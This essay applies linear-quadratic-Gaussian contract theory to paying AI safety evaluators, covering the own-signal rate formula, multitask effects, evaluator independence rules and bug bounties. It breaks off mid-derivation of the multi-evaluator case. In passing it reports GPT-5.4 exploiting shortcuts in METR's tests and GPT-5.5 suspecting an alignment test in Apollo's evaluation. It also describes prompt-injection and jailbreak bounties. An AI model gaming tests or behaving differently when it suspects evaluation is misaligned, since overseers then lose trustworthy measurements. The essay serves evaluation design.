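# Linear-quadratic-Gaussian contracts for paying several AI safety evaluators

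## The question, and the contract with a single evaluator

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose work the payer cannot watch. The payer sees a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the two sides agree beforehand how pay will depend on that result. Economists have applied the theory to sharecroppers, sales staff and chief executives. In one version, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) contract model, the best payment can be written as a formula. The model assumes that the average result rises in proportion to effort (linear), the burden of effort on the worker grows with its square (quadratic), and luck follows a normal distribution, or bell curve (Gaussian).

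An AI developer may hire outside evaluators to look for dangerous behaviour in its model. These evaluators can be firms, single researchers, other AI systems, or red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public is right to distrust companies that check their own work, and that independent auditors need deep access to non-public information. But access does not determine how hard an auditor will look. An evaluator who reports three flaws may have spent three weeks probing the model ingeniously, or may have spent an afternoon on a standard list of prompts and been lucky. A report of no flaws is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator did no work. So how strongly should an evaluator's pay depend on measured results, and what changes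 when the developer hires several evaluators at once?

Ben Tahar, Possamaï and Tan (2026), in *Optimal incentive scheme for ESG disclosure*, solve a contract of this kind for a payer with many agents, which are companies that disclose environmental and social data. Applying their method to AI evaluators is an extrapolation beyond their paper, and whether it holds depends on assumptions that were not chosen with AI testing in mind.

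Contract theory on AI has mostly studied the seller of AI services. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyzes when a customer should buy a second, finer quality check if the provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an AI agent privately picks a model and a token budget, and the customer pays it a share of the output's value. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) covers subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services, where the contract's end can depend on what the customer has seen so far. An evaluator does the quality check instead of providing the service, but its effort is just as hard to observe.

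### Hidden effort and the price of risk

Economists call the problem moral hazard. One side makes the effort and the other benefits, but the contract cannot specify the effort because nobody could prove what it was. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, gives the order of events. The payer offers a contract. The other side accepts or rejects it and, after accepting, chooses how hard to work. Then both sides see the result and the payer pays. The result, or signal, has to be verifiable, meaning that either side could show it to a court.

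Both sides also know the same things when they sign. The developer knows how costly effort is for the evaluator and how much the evaluator dislikes risk; only the evaluator's later choice of effort is hidden. If the evaluator privately knew at signing that its tools were useless on this kind of model, the problem would instead be what economists call adverse selection.

The theory does not need to assume that people who work on AI safety dislike working. Holmstrom points out that the results still hold if people want to work up to some level and dislike only the effort beyond it. "Zero effort" then means the amount an evaluator would put in for a flat fee, and the contract concerns effort above that amount.

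A flat fee buys no extra effort, so some pay has to depend on the signal. If evaluators were indifferent to risk, the developer could pay them the full value of the result, charge them a fixed sum in return, and get exactly the right effort. But the signal depends partly on luck, which makes pay based on it a gamble, and most people and small organisations want compensation for taking one.

The LQG model represents an evaluator's dislike of risk with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The evaluator's satisfaction from money m is −e^(−γm), where γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. The larger γ is, the more the evaluator dislikes a given gamble. The aversion is "constant" because it doesn't change with wealth, so two evaluators with the same γ turn down the same bets even if one has ten million in the bank and the other has ten thousand.

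With CARA and normally distributed pay, a gamble has a simple price. If pay has mean M and variance V, the average of e^(−γm) is e^(−γM + γ²V/2). Some sure payment gives the same satisfaction, and solving for it gives

certainty equivalent = M − γV/2.

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the evaluator values as much as the gamble. It equals the average pay minus the risk premium, γV/2. For example, suppose an evaluator's pay averages $100,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000. If γ is 0.00001 per dollar, or 1 when money is counted in units of $100,000, the risk premium is $50,000, and the evaluator would accept a guaranteed $50,000 instead.

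### Solving for the rate

Let a stand for the evaluator's effort and x for the signal:

x = a + ε,

where ε is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The evaluator's effort costs it ca²/2 in money, so c sets how steeply the cost climbs. Pay is a fixed sum f plus a rate b on the signal:

pay = f + bx.

The own-signal rate, b, is the number the designer is after. Average pay is f + ba and its variance is b²ν², so the evaluator's certainty equivalent, after the cost of effort, is

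f + ba − ca²/2 − γb²ν²/2.

Only two of these terms contain effort. A little more effort brings in b per unit and costs ca per unit, and the evaluator stops where the two are equal:

a = b/c.

The evaluator's choice of effort does not depend on the fixed sum, so raising that sum buys no extra work. It does not depend on the noise either, although noise makes the evaluator worse off.

The evaluator must also be willing to sign. If it could earn a sure amount r elsewhere, the participation condition requires a certainty equivalent of at least r. A developer that wants to spend no more than necessary sets f so that the certainty equivalent is exactly r. As *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) stresses, the payer therefore bears the cost of the other side's effort and risk, because the fixed sum has to make up for both.

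Now the developer's side. Let each unit of effort be worth one unit of money to the developer, and let the developer be indifferent to risk for the moment. The surplus to be shared, before subtracting r, is the value of the effort less its cost and less the risk premium. With a = b/c put in, it is

surplus = b/c − b²/(2c) − γb²ν²/2.

Raising b slightly changes this by 1/c − b/c − γbν². At the best rate the change is zero, and multiplying through by c gives

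b = 1/(1 + γcν²).

Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, derives the same expression in different notation. The rate lies between zero and one, and it falls when the evaluator is more risk-averse or the signal is noisier. It also falls as c rises, because when the cost of effort climbs steeply, effort hardly responds to the rate, and a high rate exposes the evaluator to risk without producing much more work.

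When γ, c and ν all equal 1, the best rate and the resulting effort are both 0.5. That effort is worth 0.5 to the developer and costs the evaluator 0.125. The risk premium is another 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.25. If the developer could see effort and pay for it directly, effort would be 1 and the surplus 0.5, so hidden effort halves the surplus. A rate of 1 would also produce the ideal effort of 1, but it would raise the risk premium to 0.5 and leave no surplus, the same as a flat fee with no extra effort.

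The noise is the quantity a developer can most easily change, by running more or better tests. The table sets γ and c to 1 and r to 0.

| Case | Rate b | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus | Fixed sum f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| ν = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ν = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
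| Effort visible | none needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Halving the noise from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.15 to the surplus, which is the most a developer should spend on the improvement.

The last column shows that the fixed sum is negative when signals are precise, so the evaluator pays to take part and earns the money back through results. Even in the middle case, where the fixed sum is zero, pay is half the signal, and the signal is negative about 31 percent of the time. The evaluator would then owe the developer money. With a better outside option of r = 1, the fixed sum is 1 and the chance of a negative payment falls below one percent. But the formula still allows negative payments, and few evaluators would sign a contract that contained them.

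### Why a straight line?

The derivation assumed a contract of the form f + bx. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, finished in 1975) implies that a better form exists when the noise is normal and the evaluator chooses effort only once.

Under a different scheme, the developer pays a fixed wage unless the signal falls below a very low cut-off, in which case the evaluator suffers an enormous penalty. A score far enough out in the tail is close to proof that the evaluator was idle. If an evaluator chooses between effort 1 and effort 0, with ν = 1, a diligent evaluator scores below −2 about once in 740 contracts and an idle one about once in 44, so the idle evaluator is 17 times as likely to be penalised. With a cut-off of −4, the figures are about once in 3.5 million and once in 32,000, a ratio of 110.

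The penalty has to be just large enough to make effort worthwhile. A diligent evaluator's expected utility loss from the penalty is then the cost of effort divided by one less than the ratio, which is about 6 percent of that cost at the first cut-off and under 1 percent at the second. As the cut-off moves further out and penalties become rarer and harsher, this loss approaches zero. The developer gets nearly the effort and surplus it would get if it could observe effort (0.5 in the example above, compared with 0.25 under the linear contract).

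No one would offer an evaluator such a contract, because it requires unlimited penalties and exact knowledge of the noise distribution in a region where the developer will never have data. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but in his lectures he objects to simply assuming linear pay instead. He argues that a model whose best contract is absurd is probably missing something about the situation, and that the designer should find out what.

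*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) argues that Mirrlees's model leaves out the agent's freedom to adjust. Mirrlees's agent chooses a level of effort once, but real work goes on for weeks, and people can see how they are doing. Suppose a red team gets a bonus for ten confirmed flaws by the end of the month. If it has nine with three days left, it will work through the night. If it has ten, it will stop or save the eleventh for the next contract, and if it has only two, it may as well give up. A fixed rate per flaw can't be gamed this way, because one more flaw always earns the same amount.

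Their proof divides the contract into many short periods, in each of which the agent sees the history so far and chooses effort again. It assumes that both sides have CARA preferences (or that the payer is indifferent to risk), that the cost of effort is monetary, and that every period offers the same choices and the same odds. Under CARA, money already earned does not affect attitudes to the next gamble, so the problem on day 20 is the same as on day 1. The best one-period contract is therefore best in every period, and final pay is the sum of the one-period payments. In the limit of continuous time, effort controls the drift of a Brownian motion, a path made of countless small independent normal shocks, and the best contract is linear in the path's endpoint. The answer is the same as in the previous section's calculation, where the agent chooses the mean of a normal distribution once and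 the payer is restricted to linear contracts.

Stole notes that before the continuous limit, pay is linear in the counts of each kind of outcome, but not necessarily in their total value. Three results worth 50 each need not earn the same as one worth 150 and two worth nothing. An evaluator would therefore be paid separate rates for minor and critical flaws, and the rate for a critical flaw worth ten minor ones need not be ten times as high. Stole also notes that if the agent must commit to all its effort at the start, linearity fails and Mirrlees's penalties return. The theorem therefore applies reasonably well to an evaluator who probes a model for a month and watches the findings accumulate, but not to one who designs a fixed set of tests, runs it once and sends in the score.

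The assumption that shocks are independent is also open to doubt. Test results may have memory: a lucky early find may lead to others, or a lead may fade as the developer patches the model. Abi Jaber and Villeneuve (2022), in *Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts*, replace Brownian motion with a much wider family of Gaussian processes. Each has a kernel, K(T,t), which measures how much of a push at time t remains at the end, T. They prove that, for a single signal, the best contract is still linear in the final value, and the developer gains nothing from checking the signal more often. Memory does change the timing of effort, which is proportional to the kernel. If pushes fade at a rate of 1 over a contract of length 1, the evaluator starts at about 37 percent of its final effort and works hardest at the end. With several tasks, they show that a contract linear in total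 output remains optimal when effort is equally costly in every task. When it isn't, such a contract is less than optimal, and they calculate the loss.

Their formula also lets the payer be risk-averse, with coefficient γ_P:

b = (γ_P + 1/κ)/(γ + γ_P + 1/κ).

Here κ is the steepness of the effort cost in their units. The size of the noise does not appear separately because effort in their model passes through the same kernel as the noise, so a noisier signal also responds more to effort. For constant noise over one unit of time, κ equals cν², and setting γ_P = 0 then gives the earlier formula.

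With every coefficient at 1, this rate is two thirds, higher than the 0.5 for a developer indifferent to risk. The payer in their model owns the output, including the part due to luck, and a higher rate passes more of that luck to the agent. This assumption makes sense for a firm's profits but is less clear for a test score, where the noise is mostly measurement error and a lucky result doesn't make the developer better off. If noise reaches the developer only through the payments it makes, repeating the derivation gives b = 1/(1 + (γ + γ_P)cν²), or one third. A cautious developer should therefore set the rate above 0.5 in the first case and below it in the second, so the designer has to settle which case applies before computing the rate.

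Linear pay can also be defended without assuming CARA or normal noise. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about a payer who knows only some of the actions open to the agent. Under broad conditions, a linear contract gives this payer the best guarantee against the unknown actions. The result assumes that agents are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative, so it does not give the rate derived above. Linear contracts are also not always best when the payer knows all the actions. In the survey's small worked example, the best linear contract earns the payer 3, while the best contract of any shape earns 3.5. A developer who cannot list all the ways an evaluator might raise its score may reasonably accept such a loss in return for the guarantee.

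### What a designer has to check

The formula is only as good as the conditions behind it, and several of them look doubtful for AI evaluation.

- The signal must be verifiable, and a higher signal must mean more of what the developer wants. If an evaluator can raise its score by some route other than careful testing, a higher rate pays for that too.
- Effort must move the average signal in proportion and leave its spread alone, at a cost that is close to quadratic.
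- The noise must be close to normal. Counts of rare flaws are not. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, offer a numerical method for count data and for curved pay schedules, where no closed formula is available.
- The evaluator must be able to adjust its effort as results come in, under conditions that stay much the same throughout the contract.
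- Risk aversion must not depend on wealth, and the developer must know its size. Abi Jaber and Villeneuve, who keep the CARA assumption, acknowledge evidence that people tolerate a given risk better as they grow richer.
- The evaluator must be able to owe money. Limited liability, the condition that it never pays the developer, is absent from the derivation and from the model of Ben Tahar and colleagues alike.
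- The developer must keep to the contract once the work is over. At that point the risk no longer motivates anyone, and both sides would gain by swapping the uncertain payment for a sure one. An evaluator who expects the swap has no reason to make the effort.
- With several evaluators, the errors in their signals must be independent. Evaluators who test the same model with similar tools will often miss the same things.
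- The developer must actually want the effort. The derivation gives each unit of it a positive value, whereas a company close to a launch date may prefer that nobody looks too hard. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

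## Choosing what an evaluator's payment may depend on

The formula for the rate needs a signal, and an AI evaluator produces several possible ones: a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", a list of flaws of varying severity, and, if the developer slips in test cases with known answers, a score for accuracy. Both sides must be able to check the signal in the contract afterwards. The developer will get more of whatever that signal measures, which may not be careful testing.

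### The verdict

Anyone can verify that an evaluator wrote "safe", but it is much harder to establish whether the model was safe. If a released model causes serious harm, the "safe" verdict was wrong, but a year without serious harm is only weak evidence that the verdict was right. When an evaluator writes "unsafe" and the developer holds the model back, nobody learns whether it would have caused serious harm.

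An evaluator can also change its verdict just by typing a different word, whereas in the LQG model it can raise the signal only by working. A bonus for "safe" therefore rewards the evaluator for keeping quiet about problems it finds, and a bonus for "unsafe" rewards false alarms.

A bonus for "safe" verdicts could make those verdicts less informative. Suppose, for example, that outsiders think a model has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and that an honest evaluator passes every safe model and catches 80 percent of unsafe ones. A "safe" verdict then raises the outsiders' confidence to 92 percent. If the bonus leads the evaluator to hide half of the unsafe models it catches, the same verdict raises their confidence only to 80 percent. If they suspect a bonus but can't see its size, they may ignore the verdict.

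Even an honest verdict depends on effort that readers can't see. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still climbing at the highest budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens could have understated the models' ability in good faith.

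Checking can move a result just as far in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A contract that based payment on the first estimate would have rewarded skipping the review.

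### What developers pay assessors now

In current practice, an evaluator's payment usually does not depend on its verdict. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It also says that no payment ever depends on the results.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, by contrast regards free work as a subsidy to private companies. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical and caps their share of its revenue at 10 percent.

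Evaluators have also begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, holds that evaluators working inside AI companies should accept no payment or other reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings". It also calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident that they will keep their money after an unflattering report.

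The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as one example of suitable terms. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 2025, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the standard's main clauses on independence, which bar the company under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

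Financial auditing has had a stricter rule for much longer. Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accountant who provides any service to an audit client for a contingent fee is not independent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has a matching rule. Under that rule, a fee is contingent if the client owes it only if the work reaches a specified finding, or if the amount otherwise depends on the finding or result.

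That definition covers more than verdicts. An auditor can't charge extra for a clean opinion, or charge for each accounting error it finds. The Forum's wording, read plainly, is just as broad, so an evaluator that accepts it also gives up payment per flaw. *Independence and Safeguards*, from a UMass Chan Medical School service that assesses clinical AI, promises only that fees don't depend on *favourable* findings.

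Auditors receive the same fee whatever opinion they give, but the penalties they face for careless work depend on whether the opinion was sound. Investors can sue an auditor that approves false accounts, and regulators can fine it or bar it from practice. AI evaluators also receive a flat fee, but so far they face little of this liability.

### The formula with the rate set to zero

If pay may not vary with the verdict, the own-signal rate on the verdict must be zero, so the formula no longer determines it. Unless the contract includes another signal, the evaluator receives only the fixed sum, and the whole surplus of 0.25 in the earlier example is lost.

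The formula gives a positive rate for any finite amount of noise, so it never produces this ban. The ban has to come from outside the model, which doesn't include a public that needs to believe the result. A designer has to set the rate to zero first and then look for other signals.

Flat fees and free tokens make more sense once the evaluator has reasons of its own to work. Let s be what a unit of effort is worth to the evaluator in reputation or conviction, and let t be the cost of the tokens that the effort uses up. With the cost of effort as before, the evaluator chooses

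a = (b + s − t)/c.

With b = 0, s = 0.3, t = 0.2 and c = 1, effort is 0.1. If the developer supplies the tokens, effort rises to 0.3, and the evaluator gains nothing by favouring either verdict. So a developer that can't reward results can still increase effort by supplying tokens, if the evaluator already cares about the work. An evaluator with s = 0 and nothing to gain from results does no extra work, however many tokens it gets.

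An evaluator may still gain from a particular verdict when the contractual rate on it is zero. Suppose a future contract would bring an evaluator $400,000 in profit, and a "safe" verdict raises the chance of getting it from 50 to 70 percent. That verdict is then worth an expected $80,000 to the evaluator. The developer could offset this with an $80,000 bonus for "unsafe", but the rules also forbid that bonus, and in practice nobody knows the right amount.

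Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 mostly doesn't cover such rewards. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. METR's team for the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic could correctly answer "No" even though one member was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman documents ties but doesn't show that any of them changed a verdict. Still, a job offer counts as a payment in the model, and it may be larger than any fee.

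Evaluators also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that takes no money can still be left with nothing to evaluate if the developer doesn't invite it back. METR, for example, based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge of earlier models, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

The hidden reward can also favour a harsh verdict. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four organisations that began work inside the company in November 2026. As Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still holds the stake, a direct competitor of OpenAI owns part of Goodfire. The public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake.

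FAR.AI's cap limits the problem, and a designer can calculate the limit. If its revenue were $10 million, losing every for-profit developer would cost it at most $1 million. Other proposals would have someone other than the developer pay, an option that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses under financial independence.

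### Paying by the finding

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which is the kind of payment the Forum tells assessors not to accept. For years the rewards covered conventional software flaws. OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the bounty it launched in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

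OpenAI has since found some safety issues discrete enough for a bounty. In March 2026, it opened a public safety bounty programme (OpenAI, 2026), with rewards of up to $7,500 according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The programme pays for prompt injections, among other flaws. In a prompt injection, text planted by an attacker takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme doesn't pay for general jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

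A private OpenAI programme pays for jailbreaks in biology. In July 2026, the company raised its reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the whole of a predefined biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. In November, OpenAI also raised rewards in its general security bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

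A finding is easier to verify than a verdict because someone else can repeat it. But language models behave partly at random, so a test of whether an attack "works at least half the time" is more reliable with more attempts. Suppose a developer tries an attack ten times and pays the evaluator if it succeeds at least five times. An attack that works 40 percent of the time will pass about 37 percent of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, it will pass only about 3 percent of the time. The contract should therefore fix the number of attempts, and the developer should expect to pay for running them.

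Severity is harder to check, and the developer usually decides it. A developer that rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" saves money, and the finder can do little about it. An outside judge could settle disputes over clear technical flaws, but much of what safety evaluators look for is less clear-cut. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible, fixable and widely agreed to be undesirable, from behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation or bad handling of a mental health crisis. Transluce puts most of the issues it assesses in the behavioural group and judges them case by case. A contract that pays per finding would work well only for the smaller security group.

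The number of flaws an evaluator reports depends on its effort, on luck, and on how many flaws the model had to begin with. The evaluator controls only its effort, so for payment purposes the model's quality counts as noise, which raises ν and lowers the best rate. Two equally diligent teams will earn very different sums if one tests a poorly protected model and the other a well-protected one. A team that does excellent work for a month and finds no flaws earns nothing, although that result may be the most useful thing a developer could hear before a launch.

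### Work that nobody counts

Payment per finding has another drawback, which the single-task formula can't represent. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom describe it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where an agent has several tasks and the payer can measure some better than others.

Suppose an evaluator spends 40 hours a week on a model for a flat fee. It spends half the time running known kinds of attack and logging each failure, and the other half reading the model's reasoning to look for dangers that nobody has listed. The developer can count logged failures but has no measure of the reading. The evaluator minds only the total number of hours, not how they are split between the two tasks.

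Now the developer adds a small bonus per logged failure. Each hour the evaluator moves from reading to logging earns it a little more and takes no extra effort, so it moves all 20. The size of the bonus doesn't change this split. A large bonus might persuade the evaluator to work 50 hours instead of 40, but it would spend all 50 on logging.

Holmström and Milgrom show that if no amount of logging is worth anything to the developer without some reading, the best linear contract in this case is a fixed wage. The best rate is then zero even if the agent is indifferent to risk, although risk was the only reason for a low rate in the single-task model.

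The uncounted work can be very valuable. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might trigger retraining or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, so a count of failures would have been close to zero. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of those samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found such signs in none of the comparison samples. This finding makes the good score much less reassuring, but a bonus per failure would have paid Apollo nothing for it.

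Few real tasks compete for time quite so completely. Let a₁ be effort on the measured task and a₂ effort on the unmeasured one, and let the evaluator's cost be

c(a₁² + a₂²)/2 + cθa₁a₂.

The number θ, between 0 and 1, says how far the tasks compete. At 0 they are separate, and at 1 only total effort matters. The evaluator values a unit of either kind of effort at s, as before, and the developer supplies the tokens. With a rate b on the measured task, the evaluator works on each until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

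s + b = c(a₁ + θa₂) and s = c(a₂ + θa₁).

Solving the pair for the unmeasured task gives

a₂ = [s(1 − θ) − θb] / [c(1 − θ²)].

A higher rate reduces unmeasured effort whenever θ is above zero. The evaluator abandons the unmeasured task once the rate b reaches s(1 − θ)/θ. With s = 1, this threshold is 1 if θ is 0.5 and 0.11 if θ is 0.9. As θ approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero, and the result matches the example of the 40 hours.

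The developer's best rate changes too. Let a unit of measured effort be worth 1 to the developer and a unit of unmeasured effort be worth w. As long as the evaluator does some of both, maximising the surplus gives

b = (1 − θw) / [1 + γcν²(1 − θ²)].

When θ = 0, this is the formula for a single task. Otherwise, the numerator subtracts the value of the work that the rate displaces. The table compares each contract with a flat fee, with γ, c, ν and s all set to 1.

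| Competition θ | Worth of unmeasured work w | Best rate | Gain over flat fee at best rate | Gain over flat fee at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

In the last row, a designer who ignored the second task and used the single-task rate of 0.5 would do worse than one who paid a flat fee. If w were above 2, the best rate would be negative, and the developer would want to charge the evaluator for each finding. Nobody will estimate θ and w precisely for a real red team, but a designer can consider whether θw is likely to be near 1. For open-ended safety research, it may well be.

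Holmström and Milgrom also consider how to divide work between people. An employer can do better by giving the measurable tasks to one agent, paid at a high rate for results, and the other tasks to a second agent on a flat wage, so that neither has to choose between the two kinds of task. OpenAI's arrangements look much like this. Bounty hunters earn money per flaw, while assessors such as Apollo receive the same compensation, if they take any, whatever they find. OpenAI says it offers compensation to keep outside assessment well funded, but doesn't say why the pay is independent of results. One obvious reason is to keep the pay from biasing the verdict. Another, from multitask theory, is that paying for results would draw effort away from work that is harder to measure, even if every evaluator were honest.

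### GitHub's bounty and the cheap report

GitHub, the code-hosting company, partly tested this reasoning in July 2026. Its security bounty faced a growing queue of reports, many of them low-effort or written by AI. In response, GitHub (2026) lowered its public rewards, created a permanent invite-only programme with much higher rewards, and limited researchers without a track record to at most four initial submissions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public payouts fell by at least half at every level of severity. A critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more.

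| Severity | Public reward | Invite-only reward | Findings needed for an invitation | Public pay for those findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000+ | 1 | $10,000 |

The single-task formula would have implied the opposite. AI reduced the effort needed to write a report, which lowers c in the model and so raises the best rate. With γ and ν at 1, cutting c from 1 to 0.25 raises the best rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The formula fails here because writing a report had become easier, while understanding GitHub's systems well enough to find a serious flaw presumably still took a lot of effort. Under the multitask model, it is better to pay less for writing reports and more for finding serious flaws.

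But a plainer explanation is that somebody at GitHub has to read every report. A bounty pays only for valid findings, so GitHub pays no reward for worthless reports but still spends a lot of staff time on them. Suppose an AI system can write a report for $2, and one report in a thousand identifies a critical flaw. Cutting the minimum reward for such a flaw from $20,000 to $10,000 lowers the average return per report from $20 to $10, which is still profitable. Lower rewards barely discourage someone whose costs are close to zero. The limit of four submissions does discourage them, unless they open new accounts.

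GitHub's terms fit both explanations. The submission limit reduces the work of reading submissions, and the gap between the public and invite-only rewards addresses their quality. The company described its aim as "You earn more by submitting better", though two valid medium findings still earn twice as much as one.

The rules for an invitation fit the aim less well. Either seven low-severity findings or one critical finding is enough, although a critical finding is worth 40 low ones in the public table. Someone with a tool that finds small but valid bugs therefore has an obvious way to qualify. GitHub announced these terms without data on how researchers would respond, so the case shows what a company chose under pressure, but not how well it worked.

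OpenAI, by contrast, raised its security rewards four months later and added a multiplier for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug. Scoring report quality measures part of the neglected work, so the developer can pay for it without lowering the rate on findings. OpenAI's engineers also use its own models to reproduce vulnerabilities, which may make extra reports easier to check than they were for GitHub.

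### Measured accuracy

To pay for accuracy, a developer needs cases with known answers. Somebody takes a set of test models, plants a flaw in some of them, and keeps a record of which ones. Suppose 10 of 20 test models contain a flaw. An evaluator that calls all 20 safe, or all 20 unsafe, gets 10 right, so to score higher it has to find out which models are flawed.

This removes the main objection to paying for verdicts, since neither answer earns more than the other. An evaluator who looks hard at a clean test model and finds nothing also gets full credit for the right answer, whereas a bounty would pay zero. And the score doesn't depend on how many flaws the developer's real model contains.

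Whoever holds the key can verify the score. If the developer holds it, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to change the answers afterwards or plant flaws that nobody could find. Fixing the key in advance or leaving it with an outsider would help. Similarly, the UMass Chan service locks its clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before anyone reviews the AI system's output.

The multitask problem comes back if evaluators can recognise the test models, because they would then work hard on those and do the minimum on the real one. If they can't tell the difference, they have to treat every model as though it might affect their pay, so the effort the developer measures is the effort it wants. The planted flaws therefore have to be realistic, and the test models have to look just like the real one when they arrive, with the same access and paperwork.

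Existing rules may not allow such pay. The Forum's phrase "contingent on the evaluator's findings" seems to cover findings about test models too. A developer could argue that this pay has a different purpose, because the verdict on the real model never affects the fee. But evaluators who have endorsed the Forum's terms would probably want an explicit exception before accepting it.

A developer can also plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of. Paying for accuracy on them rewards the search for known dangers, so an evaluator with limited hours will spend less time looking for unknown ones. If a developer hires one team to check for a well-understood hazard, such as help with making a particular class of weapon, it can reasonably pay that team more for a higher score. If it hires another to look for whatever everyone else has missed, the multitask model implies that it should offer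 a flat fee and plenty of tokens.

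## Computing payments for several evaluators

A developer that hires three evaluators could set each one's rate separately with the single-evaluator formula. It could also make evaluator A's pay depend on the results of B and C. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the developer dislikes risk and whether it benefits from a lucky test result.

The usual reason for comparing workers is that one worker's result can give information about another's effort. If evaluator B also did badly, the model was probably hard to test, so A's bad result is weaker evidence of low effort. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that competition among agents has no value apart from this information. If the errors in the evaluators' signals are independent, B's result carries no information about A's effort, so by this argument A's pay should not depend on it.

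A risk-averse payer has another reason to base each agent's pay on everyone's results. In *Optimal Multi-Agent Performance Measures for Team Contracts*, Koo, Shim and Sung (2008) solved a model in which many agents produce correlated results, and found that each agent's best pay is linear in everyone's results. Unless the payer is risk-neutral, the combined measure used to set the payments also includes a part unrelated to information about effort. In *Optimal Dynamic Incentive Contracts between a Principal and Multiple Agents*, Wasa, Akao and Uchida (2020) gave a step-by-step method for a risk-averse payer with several risk-averse agents, with infrastructure operators in mind.

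In the same line of work, Ben Tahar and colleagues assume independent signals, so the payer's risk is the only remaining reason to base an agent's pay on other agents' signals. They call these payments "cross-signal risk-sharing terms". Their contracts also depend on the price of a traded asset. The formulas below assume that the signals are uncorrelated with that asset, which removes it from the contract.

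### The contract and the evaluators' effort

There are n evaluators. Evaluator j produces the signal

x_j = a_j + ε_j,

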